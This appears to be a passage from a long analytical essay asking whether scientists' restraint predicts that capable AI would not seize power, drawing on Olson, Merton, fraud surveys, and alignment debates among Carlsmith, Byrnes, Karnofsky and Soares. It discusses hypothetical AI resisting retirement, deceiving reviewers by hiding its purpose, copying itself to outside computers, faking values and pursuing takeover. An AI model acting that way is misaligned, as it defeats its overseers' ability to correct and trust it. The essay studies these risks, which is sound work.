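Among people, the difficulty of coordinating is a considerable protection. It keeps *p* low in the rule, since anyone who wants to seize a state has to recruit others, and each recruit may have different aims or inform the police. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that democracy tends to arise on its own where several groups are strong and none can defeat the rest, as in England after the civil wars of the seventeenth century. By 1689 the leaders of the rival factions had more to gain from sharing power through Parliament than from more fighting. On this account, the English settlement needed a balance of forces but not unusually selfless leaders. AI systems could upset such a balance if they all sided together, but might preserve it if they sided with different people.

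Carlsmith describes what would happen if an AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. It would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a route that avoided whatever it was unwilling to do. Even a slight preference for a world it controlled over the best alternative would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks a superintelligent AI might plausibly have this kind of power, but that people may well be able to prevent it. In less extreme cases, contentment, scruples and fear of failure would still matter, as they do for people.

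### Death and succession

Scientists also die. This limits what they could gain from power, even if they could get it.

Suppose an ordinary year is worth 1 to a scientist, a year in power is worth 10, and reaching power takes 20 years that are too miserable or risky to be worth anything. A scientist with 30 working years left would give up 30 for a chance at 10 years of rule, worth 100, so trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 30%. A scientist with 22 years left would never gain by trying, because two years of rule are worth 20, less than the career they would replace. An agent with a thousand years left would give up 1,000 for a chance at 9,800, so its threshold would be about 10%.

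A longer life therefore makes seizing power more attractive, but the agent that lives for a thousand years also has a thousand years to lose if it fails. The chance of success it needs to justify an attempt therefore levels off near 10% instead of falling to zero. Mortality does restrain ambitious people in middle age, but in this example it only triples that threshold, and it restrains scientists far less than their tiny chance of success does.

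Death also affects everyone else, because it ends the rule of those who do win power. Olson explains why this tends to destabilize a dictatorship. A ruler with absolute power cannot allow any independent body to choose the next ruler, since a body strong enough to install a successor could also remove the incumbent. Nobody can be sure who will rule next, so rivals fight over it. Olson thought that autocrats fall for reasons such as succession crises, and that people rarely overthrow a determined autocrat merely because they would be better off without him. Stalin's heirs began to release prisoners within weeks of his death in 1953, and China's economic reforms began two years after Mao died. An AI that did not age, or that could hand power to an exact copy, would not face a succession crisis.

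Rulers who live for ever might treat their subjects better than mortal ones would. Olson compared a ruler to a bandit who has settled down. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, but a stationary one does better by taking a regular share and keeping other thieves away, because his victims then go on producing. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose subjects seem to have preferred his heavy taxes to raids by bandits. The longer a ruler expects to stay, the more he gains by protecting property and honouring contracts. One who cares only about the next year will seize any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. Olson thought subjects therefore had a selfish reason to wish the king a long life.

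By that reasoning an ageless AI should make a considerate ruler, but the argument fails for an AI that could run the economy with machines. Olson's ruler looks after his subjects because their work is his income, and Olson compares him to a rancher who waters his cattle. Such an AI would not need its subjects' work. The theory may not fit human dictators either. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the theory treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both held power for decades, and millions of their subjects died of famine.

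### A system with little to lose

Developers replace their models often, so a particular AI system may have much less time ahead of it than a human scientist has. In the rule, this lowers *Vd*. If a system expects its developers to shut it down soon, carrying on might be worth 0.1 to it instead of 1. With *Vw* still 10 and *Vf* still 0, its threshold would fall from 10% to 1%. The system would resemble Olson's autocrat with a year left, who has no reason to care about next year's harvest.

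The same is true of people to some extent. Aum Shinrikyo released its nerve agent on the Tokyo subway when its leaders expected the police to raid their premises within days and so had little left to protect by holding back.

A dying scientist differs from an AI facing retirement because power does not cure old age. For someone with a year to live, both carrying on and ruling are worth little, so the ratio between them may hardly change. An AI that seized control of its own computers, however, could cancel its retirement. Facing retirement makes carrying on worth less to the AI but leaves the value of winning unchanged, so a takeover attempt becomes worthwhile at a lower chance of success.

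A limited lifespan matters only if the system has a reason to avoid retirement. One of Carlsmith's conditions for dangerous power-seeking is that the AI cares about results far enough ahead for it to gain power and use it. A system that wants only to finish ten minutes of coding does not meet this condition, and would lose nothing by being switched off afterwards. A system with a longer-term aim may not mind retirement either if it expects its successor to pursue the same aim, but it would have a reason to resist if it expected a successor with different goals.

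Developers can also try to raise *Vd*, the value of carrying on. Shulman suggests building systems whose wants take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning a fight. If such a commitment raised *Vd* from 0.1 to 0.6, the threshold in the example would rise from 1% to 6%. If an AI were nearly satisfied, like the second person above, with a *Vd* of 9.5, the threshold would be 95%.

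The commitment is hard to make credible. Olson observed that an autocrat's promise not to confiscate property is never completely believable, because he can overrule any judge. An AI that relied on its developer's promise would be in the same position as the autocrat's subjects, since it could not go to court if the developer broke the promise. Human scientists can usually sue an employer who breaks a contract and find another job.

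## Institutions that hold scientists in check

Scientists need the support of employers, funders, journals and ethics boards to do research, and can lose it by misbehaving. Similarly, courts protect scientists' contracts but can also send them to prison. If these institutions are the main reason scientists are harmless, the example of human scientists is reassuring about AI only if the same institutions could restrain an AI.

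### What each check requires

Most research needs other people's money, equipment and labour, so a scientist whom nobody trusts soon has to stop. Formal checks constrain scientists further.

| Check | What it can detect | Penalty | What it assumes about the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders, employers and colleagues | Unreliable or secretive conduct over years | No grants, job or collaborators | Needs help, and keeps one name for a whole career |
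| Peer review | Weak reasoning and implausible results | Rejection | Writes slowly enough for others to read the work |
| Replication | Results that other laboratories cannot reproduce | Retraction and disgrace | Cares about being believed years later |
| Licences and ethics boards | Plans to use dangerous materials or human subjects | No permission or supplies | Asks before starting |
| Criminal law | Theft, fraud and injury, usually afterwards | Fines and prison | Has money and freedom to lose |
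| Professional norms | Conduct that colleagues disapprove of | Disapproval and guilt | Wants to belong, and has absorbed the profession's values |

All of these checks have gaps. Reviewers usually read a manuscript without the laboratory records behind it, so they are poor at catching invented data. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön published several celebrated papers from Bell Labs before colleagues noticed, in 2002, that he had reused graphs across different experiments. Ethics boards depend on researchers to seek approval honestly. He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, relied on forged approval papers for the experiment that produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a court imprisoned him after the children had been born. In both cases the penalty came too late to prevent the act, but it could still deter others, because the offenders were identifiable people with careers to lose.

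In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton grouped the informal rules of science into four norms. Universalism means judging a claim by the evidence, whoever makes it. Communism, in his sense, means discoveries belong to everyone and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Disinterestedness means not bending research to personal advantage, and organised scepticism means testing claims before accepting them.

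Merton attributed scientists' honesty to "rigorous policing" by rival experts, who can check one another's results. He saw no satisfactory evidence that science recruits people of exceptional integrity. Scientists have all sorts of motives, he argued, but their profession is distinctive in the control it exercises over its members. They follow these norms because they fear sanctions and, so far as they have absorbed the norms, because breaking them would trouble their consciences.

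If Merton is right, LeCun's inference from Einstein is much weaker. Merton also thought the policing weakens when scientists deal mainly with lay people, who cannot tell sound claims from false ones. An AI whose users cannot follow its work would be in that position from the start.

### How much the checks miss

The annals of science, in which Merton saw a "virtual absence of fraud", record only the frauds that somebody exposed. Surveys that ask scientists directly find much more. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) reviewed 21 surveys and pooled the results of 18. In the seven that asked scientists about their own conduct, about 2% (confidence interval 0.9% to 4.5%) admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. Up to a third admitted other questionable practices, such as dropping data points on a gut feeling.

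Fanelli also cites two estimates of how often the US government confirms fraud: one in 100,000 scientists and one in 10,000. The admitted rate is therefore 200 to 2,000 times the confirmed rate. The comparison is rough, because the figures may cover different periods and "modified" can include milder offences. Using only surveys that asked about "fabrication" or "falsification" halves the admitted rate to about 1%, but the authorities still seem to miss nearly all fraud.

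In 12 surveys, about 14% of scientists knew of a colleague who had fabricated, falsified or modified data, although several people may have reported the same case. In the surveys that asked what happened next, only around half of the alleged cases led to any action. According to *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices in the Netherlands Code*, three meta-analyses, the latest from 2021, put admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism at 2% to 3% and other questionable practices at 10% to 13%.

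People have good reason to lie about fraud even in an anonymous survey. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) tried to get round this in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* with a method called randomised response. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. No single "yes" incriminates anyone, but if 54% of people say yes, about 8% of those who answered truthfully were admitting fraud.

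A survey of researchers in every field in the Netherlands received 6,813 completed responses. An estimated 4.3% of respondents had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified it. About one in twelve had done at least one of these. Of all respondents, 51.3% said they often engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices. The most common was leaving valid negative results unpublished.

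The response rate was only about 21% at the institutions where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate it, and nobody knows whether researchers who had cheated were more or less likely to reply. Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues (2021), in *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, obtained 7,291 responses from 31,206 questionnaires and found self-reported misconduct rates of only 0.2% to 0.3%. Dutch researchers are unlikely to be more than ten times as dishonest as Norwegian ones, so much of the gap probably comes from the different ways the questions were asked. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed researchers in five countries about questionable practices and warned that people often confuse the share of researchers who have ever used a practice with how often they use it.

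Faking a graph is different from trying to seize power, and the institutions that guard plutonium against theft are much stricter than journals. But the surveys do show that ordinary scientific review misses most deliberate cheating, so review alone cannot explain the peaceful record of science. Much of the rest of the explanation must be stricter controls on dangerous materials, the small chance that any individual could do great harm, or scientists' own restraint.

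### Whether penalties or norms do the work

Gopalakrishna and colleagues also measured respondents' attitudes, which gives some evidence about why most people don't cheat. Researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct admitted less fabrication and falsification. An increase of one standard deviation in expected detection went with odds of admitting either that were more than a third lower, equivalent to a drop from 8.3% to about 5%. The same increase in agreement with scientific norms went with odds about a fifth lower, equivalent to a drop to a little under 7%, though this result was only borderline statistically significant.

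Questionable practices, by contrast, were unrelated to expected detection by reviewers, but they were somewhat less common among scientists who agreed more with the norms. Fear of reviewers may therefore deter gross fraud, while conscience may matter more for everyday corner-cutting that hardly anyone would notice. But this was a single survey at one point in time, and cause and effect could run the other way, since someone who has faked data and got away with it has learned that reviewers miss things.

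Scientists who accept a norm do not always obey it. Survey respondents rated their agreement with scientific norms at 6.1 on average, on a scale of 1 to 7, but their colleagues' adherence at only 4.2. Half of the respondents admitted to frequent questionable practices.

Penalties also depend on norms, because people have to be willing to impose them. In 2011 three young researchers reported Diederik Stapel, a prominent Dutch psychologist who had invented data for years, even though accusing him could have ended their careers. Suppose a community of 1,000 researchers can investigate 50 people a year. If 20 are cheating and suspicion mostly falls on the right people, the community can investigate all of them. If all 1,000 are cheating, including the investigators, each has a 5% chance of being investigated that year.

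Scientific institutions can control a minority who reject scientific norms when most scientists accept them. They might restrain one badly behaved AI among honest human colleagues, provided it had something to lose. They would do much less against a workforce of AI copies that all had the same fault, particularly if some of the copies were also the reviewers.

### Asilomar and the weapons laboratories

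Scientists have sometimes agreed to restrain themselves before any harm occurred. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer-causing genes. No laboratory seems to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on these rules.

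Conditions favoured the Asilomar pause. Only a few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most relied on public funders who could withdraw their grants. The pause lasted months, and the biologists had a personal reason for caution, since they would have been the first infected. Later experience suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than they had feared, so the pause did not show whether scientists would permanently give up something valuable.

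In the same years the Soviet Union, which had signed a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that used the new genetic methods to develop them. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Like other scientists, they depended on their salaries, their colleagues and the good opinion of their superiors, and this kept them working on anthrax and plague. When a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat.

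Merton wrote that in wartime the man of science "may be converted into a man of war", and gave the example of a nationalist manifesto that 93 German scientists and scholars signed in 1914. One of them was the chemist Fritz Haber, who organised the first large chlorine gas attack the next year. The profession did not cast him out, and he received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for 1918 for his work on ammonia. Criminal law can fail too. Unit 731 carried out lethal experiments on prisoners for the Japanese army, but after the Second World War American officials protected its leaders from prosecution in exchange for their data.

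An institution's penalties restrain only conduct its leaders want to prevent. The Aum chemists and the Soviet weapons scientists were dangerous because they obeyed their leaders, and an AI that reliably deferred to bad leaders would be dangerous for the same reason.

### AI inside ordinary scientific review

One reply to the pessimists is that people have carried out many ambitious plans without destroying humanity because they check their work. Before the first atomic test, for example, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. A mixed team of people and slightly superhuman AI systems should then be no more dangerous than human science if its work goes through the usual reviews. On this view, the danger lies in letting one system plan research and carry it out in an automated laboratory with nobody checking.

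This is plausible while people run the experiments, control the materials and understand the results. But the physicists who checked the atmosphere calculation all wanted to survive the test. Their check guarded against honest mistakes, and an AI that wanted a harmful result might pass such a review by hiding its purpose.

Another problem with peer review is that it tests whether a paper's claims are true, not how the researcher behaved. An AI system could copy itself to an outside computer while doing the research and still write a truthful paper. A malicious system would have strong reason to keep its science accurate, because good results would win it more trust and equipment.

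AI systems could also produce more papers than people can review carefully. If 100,000 copies of an AI each wrote one paper a week, they would produce 5.2 million a year, about as many as all human researchers together. AI systems could review the papers too, but reviewers that are copies of the researchers may share their blind spots and their reasons to ignore problems.

Reputation is also a poor check on AI. A disgraced scientist cannot easily take on a new identity, but a developer can retrain a model, rename it or start a fresh copy with no memory of the offence. It is unclear what would count as punishing the system that misbehaved, since a copy may lose very little by being shut down.

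The assumption that holds up best is that AI, like human scientists, depends on others. AI systems need electricity, computers and, for now, people to handle chemicals and cells, all of which can be withheld as funders withhold grants. This protection weakens as companies automate laboratories and give agents their own budgets. It is therefore reasonable to claim that AI working as a junior colleague would be no more dangerous than human scientists, but nothing obliges a laboratory to keep AI in that role once doing so becomes slow and expensive.

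### Rules written for AI agents

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would adapt institutions to AI agents instead of relying on those that constrain scientists. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey it. Such an agent would be loyal to its user only within the law and would refuse illegal orders. Earlier lawyers imagined translating a few rules into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that today's systems can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability.

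They are especially concerned about governments. Officials can refuse an unlawful order, and a government staffed by obedient "AI henchmen" would lose that protection. Lawsuits are a weak remedy because legal immunity often shields both officials and the state. The proposal applies directly to the weapons laboratories, because an agent that refused illegal orders would have been less useful to Biopreparat than many of its scientists were. The proposal would give no protection where a government had made the harmful act legal.

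Law-following AI is mostly a proposal for internal restraint, since developers would have to give the agent a strong motive to obey. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that O'Keefe and colleagues build on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others and assumes that they have their own obligation to follow the law. For human employees, upbringing and the threat of prison help make that assumption true. For an AI, developers would have to make it true through training. Karnofsky and Soares were arguing about how difficult it is to instill a dependable motive. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe law-following AI more cautiously, as a "plausibly desirable" technology.

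Existing law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when a system does them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, many agents might learn to get round the rules against manipulating financial markets. Many crimes also require *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which is hard to establish for a machine.

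Other proposals don't try to change what the agent wants. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) treats institutions as a way to make theft a worse choice than trade, even for someone who remains greedy, and applies this idea to the parts of an AI system. *Institutional AI* (2026) recommends monitoring agents while they run and imposing sanctions severe enough to make compliance each agent's best choice whatever the others do. Another 2026 paper with the same main title applies the approach to language models that collude in simulated markets. It relies on public rules and a permanent log, and treats the agents as black boxes that respond to incentives.

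Let *g* be what an agent gains by breaking a rule, *d* the chance that monitors catch it and *S* what the sanction costs it. Obeying is the better choice if

*d* × *S* > *g*

If monitors catch one violation in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the agent's gain to deter it. An operator could probably arrange this for price-fixing by cutting off the agent's access to the market. But a takeover could gain the agent more than the operator can take away, and an agent that succeeded would also escape the penalty. Penalties are therefore most useful against the many small offences and least useful against a takeover, the offence that worries Yudkowsky.

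*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes seven principles for governing populations of agents, and warns that formal rules may lead to unintended forms of collective organisation. Agents that cooperate well may still produce unreliable results. Human institutions have the same problem, as Biopreparat's efficient cooperation shows.

In September 2026 the companies that build the most capable systems accepted some oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI laboratories and committed his company to this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026). Later that month six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal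 controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026).

Evaluators inside a laboratory can see training records and unreleased models, which a journal's reviewers never see. They also put pressure on companies and executives, who have reputations, money and legal identities to lose, so the assumptions that fail for an AI mostly hold for its makers. The penalties are weak, however, because the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dislikes an auditor's findings can carry on and suffer only some embarrassment. The biologists who accepted the Asilomar rules depended on grants that officials could withdraw, while these companies get most of their money from investors and customers.

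## Shared values, and whether an AI that imitates people would have them

Most scientists would presumably refuse to release a plague to gain control of a country, even if nobody could catch them. Defenders of the argument from scientists can use this point against anyone who attributes scientists' peaceful record to police, rivals or old age. Like other people, scientists feel sympathy for victims, dread disgrace and want to keep liking themselves. In the decision rule given earlier, the inhibition *I* against mass killing would be so large that even certain success would not make the attempt worthwhile.

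Nobody can directly test whether most scientists would refuse to kill a million people in exchange for a country. The evidence is mostly that people resist smaller temptations every day, often when nobody is watching. The claim is still plausible for most people, but it applies to AI only if an AI capable of research would have similar feelings, and that depends on where people get them.

### The wish for approval

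In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces much of human restraint to reward signals in the brain. Byrnes expects future AI to plan ruthlessly, and he thought people who share this view should explain why humans mostly do not. He was not satisfied with the usual explanation, that humans are not clever or reflective enough.

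The brain has built-in signals that make pain feel bad and make food feel good to a hungry person. Byrnes argues that another signal, which he calls Approval Reward, responds to how other people feel about us. If Ann is talking to Zoe and Zoe seems pleased, Ann feels good, and if Zoe seems upset, Ann feels bad. The signal then also fires when Zoe is absent and Ann only imagines what Zoe would think. Ann comes to follow rules when nobody is watching, take pride in it, and want to punish people who break them. Byrnes thinks the signal probably fires thousands of times a day in most people. He hypothesizes that it comes from a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain.

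If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting to be seen following the rules, and to deceive people when that is easier. Human approval differs from ordinary rewards like this one because its reward signal responds to a person's own thoughts as well as to visible conduct. A person can feel ashamed of a plan they have never mentioned and will never carry out.

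Approval also affects how people plan. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor takes a chemistry class, although the career is 15 years away and he has never experienced its rewards. Byrnes thinks the student does this because the plan already makes him proud. People are therefore suspicious of long plans that win no admiration along the way. When some people took highly paid jobs to give the money to charity, outsiders tended to assume they really wanted the perks. A plot to seize power by killing people would begin with months of secret preparation that the plotter's friends would find appalling, so for most people every early step would feel bad, however large the prize.

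Byrnes guesses that about 99% of people follow and enforce norms for their own sake, and that the rest are sociopaths or similar. One of his examples is a former boss, whom he regards as a high-functioning sociopath and who now heads research at a major American university. He thinks courts and police forces work because the 99% put their own effort into catching the others. Byrnes has no survey to support the 99% figure, though, and people who respect norms for their own sake evidently still cheat sometimes, since the Dutch survey estimated that one researcher in twelve had recently fabricated or falsified data.

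The account fits scientists less well than people in general. Byrnes explained in the comments that he was describing the median person, and that most successful scientists and company founders are unusually deliberate planners. He thinks planning explains what people can achieve, while approval has more to do with what they want. That is somewhat reassuring, because a scientist who wants credit needs colleagues who are alive and free to judge the work. But Byrnes suspects that the desire to dominate comes from a separate drive, and Feist found that creative scientists score high on dominance.

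Seeking approval can also lead to bad behavior if the people giving it have bad values. Byrnes says that nearly everyone can come to take pride in a norm "no matter what the norm is", which would explain how Biopreparat staffed its laboratories. One reader of his post, who had been unhealthily selfless, reported replacing the imagined judge in their head with a fictional character of their choosing. The reader soon felt proud of acting selfishly, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is a single anecdote, but an AI that could edit itself might make the same change much more easily.

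Byrnes thinks that whether an AI would have anything like Approval Reward depends on how people build it. Language models learn largely by imitating human writing, and to some extent they show the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. Pessimists answer that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side on that, because he does not expect language models to reach general human-level ability. He expects the AI that reaches it to learn mainly from rewards, as AlphaZero learned to play Go. Such an AI would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Even a faithful version might work differently in a system that did not grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society.

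Byrnes lists LeCun among others who expect AI of this second kind. If both are right, the AI LeCun has in mind would by default lack the feelings that help keep an Einstein harmless. LeCun could reply, as he did to Russell, that engineers will supply a substitute.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe AI agents as still unconstrained by social norms and institutional structures. If so, learning to write like people who respect norms does not by itself bind an agent to those norms.

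### Values that people learn

In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope drew a more hopeful lesson from human beings. Theorists had proposed elaborate mathematical schemes for building an AI that cares about real diamonds rather than its own sensor readings or beliefs. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already care about diamonds, so some process must produce such minds, and researchers can study it. The same reasoning applies to kindness. A child who loves a dog goes on loving it after learning that it is made of cells, and theorists had struggled to guarantee that kind of stability in theory.

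They also disputed Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution. Evolution produced a learning process, and each person's values grow out of that process through experience instead of coming directly from evolution. Turner and Pope expect the first highly capable AI systems to form values more as a person does within one lifetime than as a species does over a million years. They therefore think it matters little that evolution failed to make people want as many descendants as possible.

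Byrnes and Turner and Pope agree that the human mechanism is worth studying, but they differ on how much it depends on special features of the brain. If people acquire their values mostly through general learning, an AI trained on suitable experience could also acquire durable values, but if those values depend mostly on a particular circuit in the hypothalamus, an AI without an equivalent could have the same experiences and learn only to fake the values. Turner and Pope conceded that human brains might have such special features, and said that researchers would badly need to know.

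Some readers objected that human values look stable only because people cannot change themselves much. One argued that if a person could rewrite their own mind, the parts that survived might include little of what we now call human values. Pope and Turner's side answered arguments of this type by saying that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight also govern aircraft that can. The analogy is a fair warning against giving up early. But people had to build and fly the aircraft before anyone knew that the principles held at that size, and a failed test of a very powerful AI could do far more harm than a plane crash.

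### Kindness when power is unequal

Another reader thought that people treat one another decently partly because they have similar amounts of power. We are much less considerate of animals. The reader also doubted that someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent would grow up kind.

Animals, which cannot object to how people treat them, are the clearest case. People kill around 80 billion land animals a year for food, and farming became harsher in many ways as science and industry gave people more control over it. Scientists have treated animals harshly too. In the 1950s and 1960s the American psychologist Harry Harlow kept infant monkeys in total isolation for up to a year to study the effects, which were devastating. His colleagues approved of his work, and he received the National Medal of Science in 1967.

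Scientists have treated powerless people in a similar way. From 1932 to 1972, doctors in the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis and did not treat them for it, even long after penicillin became the standard cure. The doctors were open about the study within their profession and published papers on it. Peter Buxtun, a venereal disease investigator in the service, complained internally from 1966 and later took the story to the press. He acted as Byrnes would predict of a person who cares about norms, but the study had run for decades before anyone like him stopped it.

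Some people do care about creatures that can do nothing for them. One of the pair's supporters, a vegan, made this point in defence of the human example, adding that engineers need only make one artificial system resemble people who are kind to the weak, not reform a whole civilisation. This reply is reasonable, but it means that far fewer people could serve as the model. An AI as kind as the average scientist might treat people as the average scientist treats mice, so developers would need to identify and copy an unusually kind person.

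### Training an AI to be Alice

Karnofsky and Soares worked through an attempt to do that. They agreed on the test of danger described earlier, but the details of their case, which Karnofsky set out in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, show where they disagree.

Karnofsky chose a simple, cautious training plan. He and Soares agreed to assume that enlarging GPT-3 about a thousandfold would give the model the raw ability to stand in for today's best alignment researchers and solve most of the alignment problem by itself. For example, it might study the inner workings of neural networks until it could take itself apart and give people a version they could easily make safe. The developers would then add a very small amount of training by reward, perhaps ten episodes, to make it act exactly as one particular researcher, Alice, would. The model has to keep doing what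 Alice would do even when the research reaches questions unlike anything in its training.

Both men agreed that a fully faithful copy of Alice would be safe. Karnofsky also liked the plan because it avoids two hazards of training an AI on results. Rewarding ever more impressive results pushes the AI strongly towards gaining resources and options. Penalising only the misconduct that overseers notice teaches it to avoid what they would notice, so the training fails as a safeguard once the AI can escape them.

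If the plan had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think that more realistic plans might also succeed, perhaps with some luck. If the chance was 10% or less, he would conclude that people needed a large breakthrough.

Soares imagines the model as a crowd of small pattern-matchers, with training giving more weight to those that predict well. Early on, the model learns shallow facts, such as that Alice's favourite colour is blue, or that when she finishes examining one artificial neuron she starts on another. These soon run out, and to improve further the model must predict what Alice does once she has decoded all the neurons and has to work out how they fit together, a situation nobody has been in before.

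Soares thinks one of two things happens at this point. The model may pick up general habits that help Alice and nearly everyone else, such as asking what the goal is, gaining understanding and options, and finding and removing obstacles. These habits are also what make a planner dangerous. Or the model may fail to pick them up and do things that only look like Alice's work, in which case it is harmless but useless. It might, for example, decode the first neuron again or write many words that get it no closer to the next step.

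He thinks Alice's scruples are harder to learn. The model easily learns that she would not murder a colleague for research money. It has much less evidence about the situations that matter most, such as having just discovered a reliable way to conquer the world, or having changed its mind so many times that it can no longer get back to where it started. Human writing has many examples of people overcoming obstacles but few of people declining to take over the world when they easily could.

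If the model has learned a slightly wrong way of gaining resources, its failure to gain any will lead it to correct the mistake, but nothing in its work will reveal that it has learned a slightly wrong version of Alice's conscience. Scruples also get in the way of almost any goal, so a capable system keeps coming across reasons to follow their wording and ignore their purpose.

Selfish people usually behave decently too, which is why Soares thinks a model could predict Alice well while attributing almost any goal to her. How far this is true depends on the data. Suppose a model starts out treating a decent Alice and a selfish but prudent Alice as equally likely. A million pages of Alice being polite at work won't favor either picture if both predict them equally well. But ten passages that are each twice as likely under the decent picture, such as private diary entries, would make it about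 a thousand times as probable as the selfish one (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Soares anticipated this objection. He said the model could picture a somewhat inconsistent person rather than one who constantly chafes against society. It could then do some slightly bad philosophy, as many humans do, and conclude that she is fundamentally selfish and would secretly put a back door into the AI she is building. He called the example "blatant and implausible" and offered it only to illustrate the type.

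Soares said his confidence of about 85% came from a game he had played against himself many times. He names a way in which the trained copy would go wrong, an opponent names something in the training data that would have corrected it, and they continue until one of them has to say something far-fetched. Soares and Karnofsky each expected to win, but they had not played it through with each other. Both Soares's 85% and Karnofsky's lower figure are therefore based on careful imagination rather than observations.

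### What research does to a researcher's goals

Karnofsky's main reply is that a system could do excellent research without ever reflecting in a way that changes what it wants. He also thinks a realistic amount of training could make an AI robustly avoid obviously dangerous actions, since it only has to refrain from egregiously awful ones. He had discussed related questions with several machine-learning researchers who he believed understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he was far from sure. He guessed that even after much more thought, he might reach 70% confidence in Soares's view. He also named results about how AI systems behave that should change his mind or Soares's.

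The disagreement centres on reflection. Soares thinks a researcher at the frontier has to keep asking what the project is for. Adjusting a research agenda to suit one's larger goals is hard to separate from adjusting the goals themselves. He means that the AI would develop new concepts and start to think in new ways, as people do in research, not that it would rewrite its own code. He noted that societies capable of that much new reasoning tend to undergo large cultural changes.

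John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described the mental step from his own work. He spent several weeks trying to prove that a certain probability distribution must take a particular form, then realised that it did not. He had to back up, ask what he had hoped to get from the result, and look for another way to get it. Researchers do this over minutes when a line of algebra fails and over years when a whole approach fails. They need to because nobody knows the correct route in advance.

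Asking why it wanted something, and how else it could get it, becomes dangerous when an AI does this with one of its highest-level goals. Suppose people ask an AI to make itself correctable, and it finds that the property as they defined it is impossible. An AI with this habit will start looking for loopholes, and it is most likely to find them where its own goal differs from the one people intended. Wentworth gave this argument much less weight than Soares does, because he thinks the slow part of research is finding useful partial models among an enormous number of possible ones, while letting go of a wrong idea is relatively quick. He still thought Karnofsky's training plan would probably fail for other reasons.

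Scientists have reconsidered their largest goals. Rotblat and Hall both rethought what the atomic bomb was for, and Rotblat left the project while Hall spied on it. Reflection alone did not determine whether the result was benign, and an overseer who knew both men in 1943 would have had trouble predicting which would leave and which would spy.

One commenter replied to Soares that few top scientists seem crazy and few have done much philosophy, so ordinary incremental science should be a safe default. Another answered that some top scientists are crazy enough that giving them absolute power would be disastrous. Both are probably right. Ordinary science rarely forces people to reconsider what they fundamentally want, which helps explain why scientists seem steady. An AI that solved alignment mostly on its own would have to go beyond ordinary science.

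### When even a good copy may be unsafe

Some readers doubted that even a perfect copy of Alice would be safe. The reviewer who guessed that many people would abuse unlimited power also said that in some situations he would think it right to build machines that take over the world, though none has arisen in his life so far. A sufficiently good copy of him would therefore build them in some circumstances, and a poor copy might misjudge which ones. He argued that people who find it reassuring that Alice never took over the world in her training data are relying on the copy being imperfect. It would have to be accurate enough to do her research without being so accurate that it would do everything she might do, and he was not sure that such a copy is possible.

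Speed raises a similar worry. A commenter suggested imagining Alice with all her thinking sped up a hundredfold, perhaps through an emulation of her brain. Karnofsky said that he and Soares would probably both consider this safe, though he thought it much less realistic in the near term than the training plan, because today's methods do not produce anything equivalent. Others were less sure it would be safe, since Alice could do a century of thinking in a year and might become superhuman in effect. Several readers doubted that people's values would survive that much reflection, and one mentioned people who had reasoned their way into terrible conduct within an ordinary lifespan.

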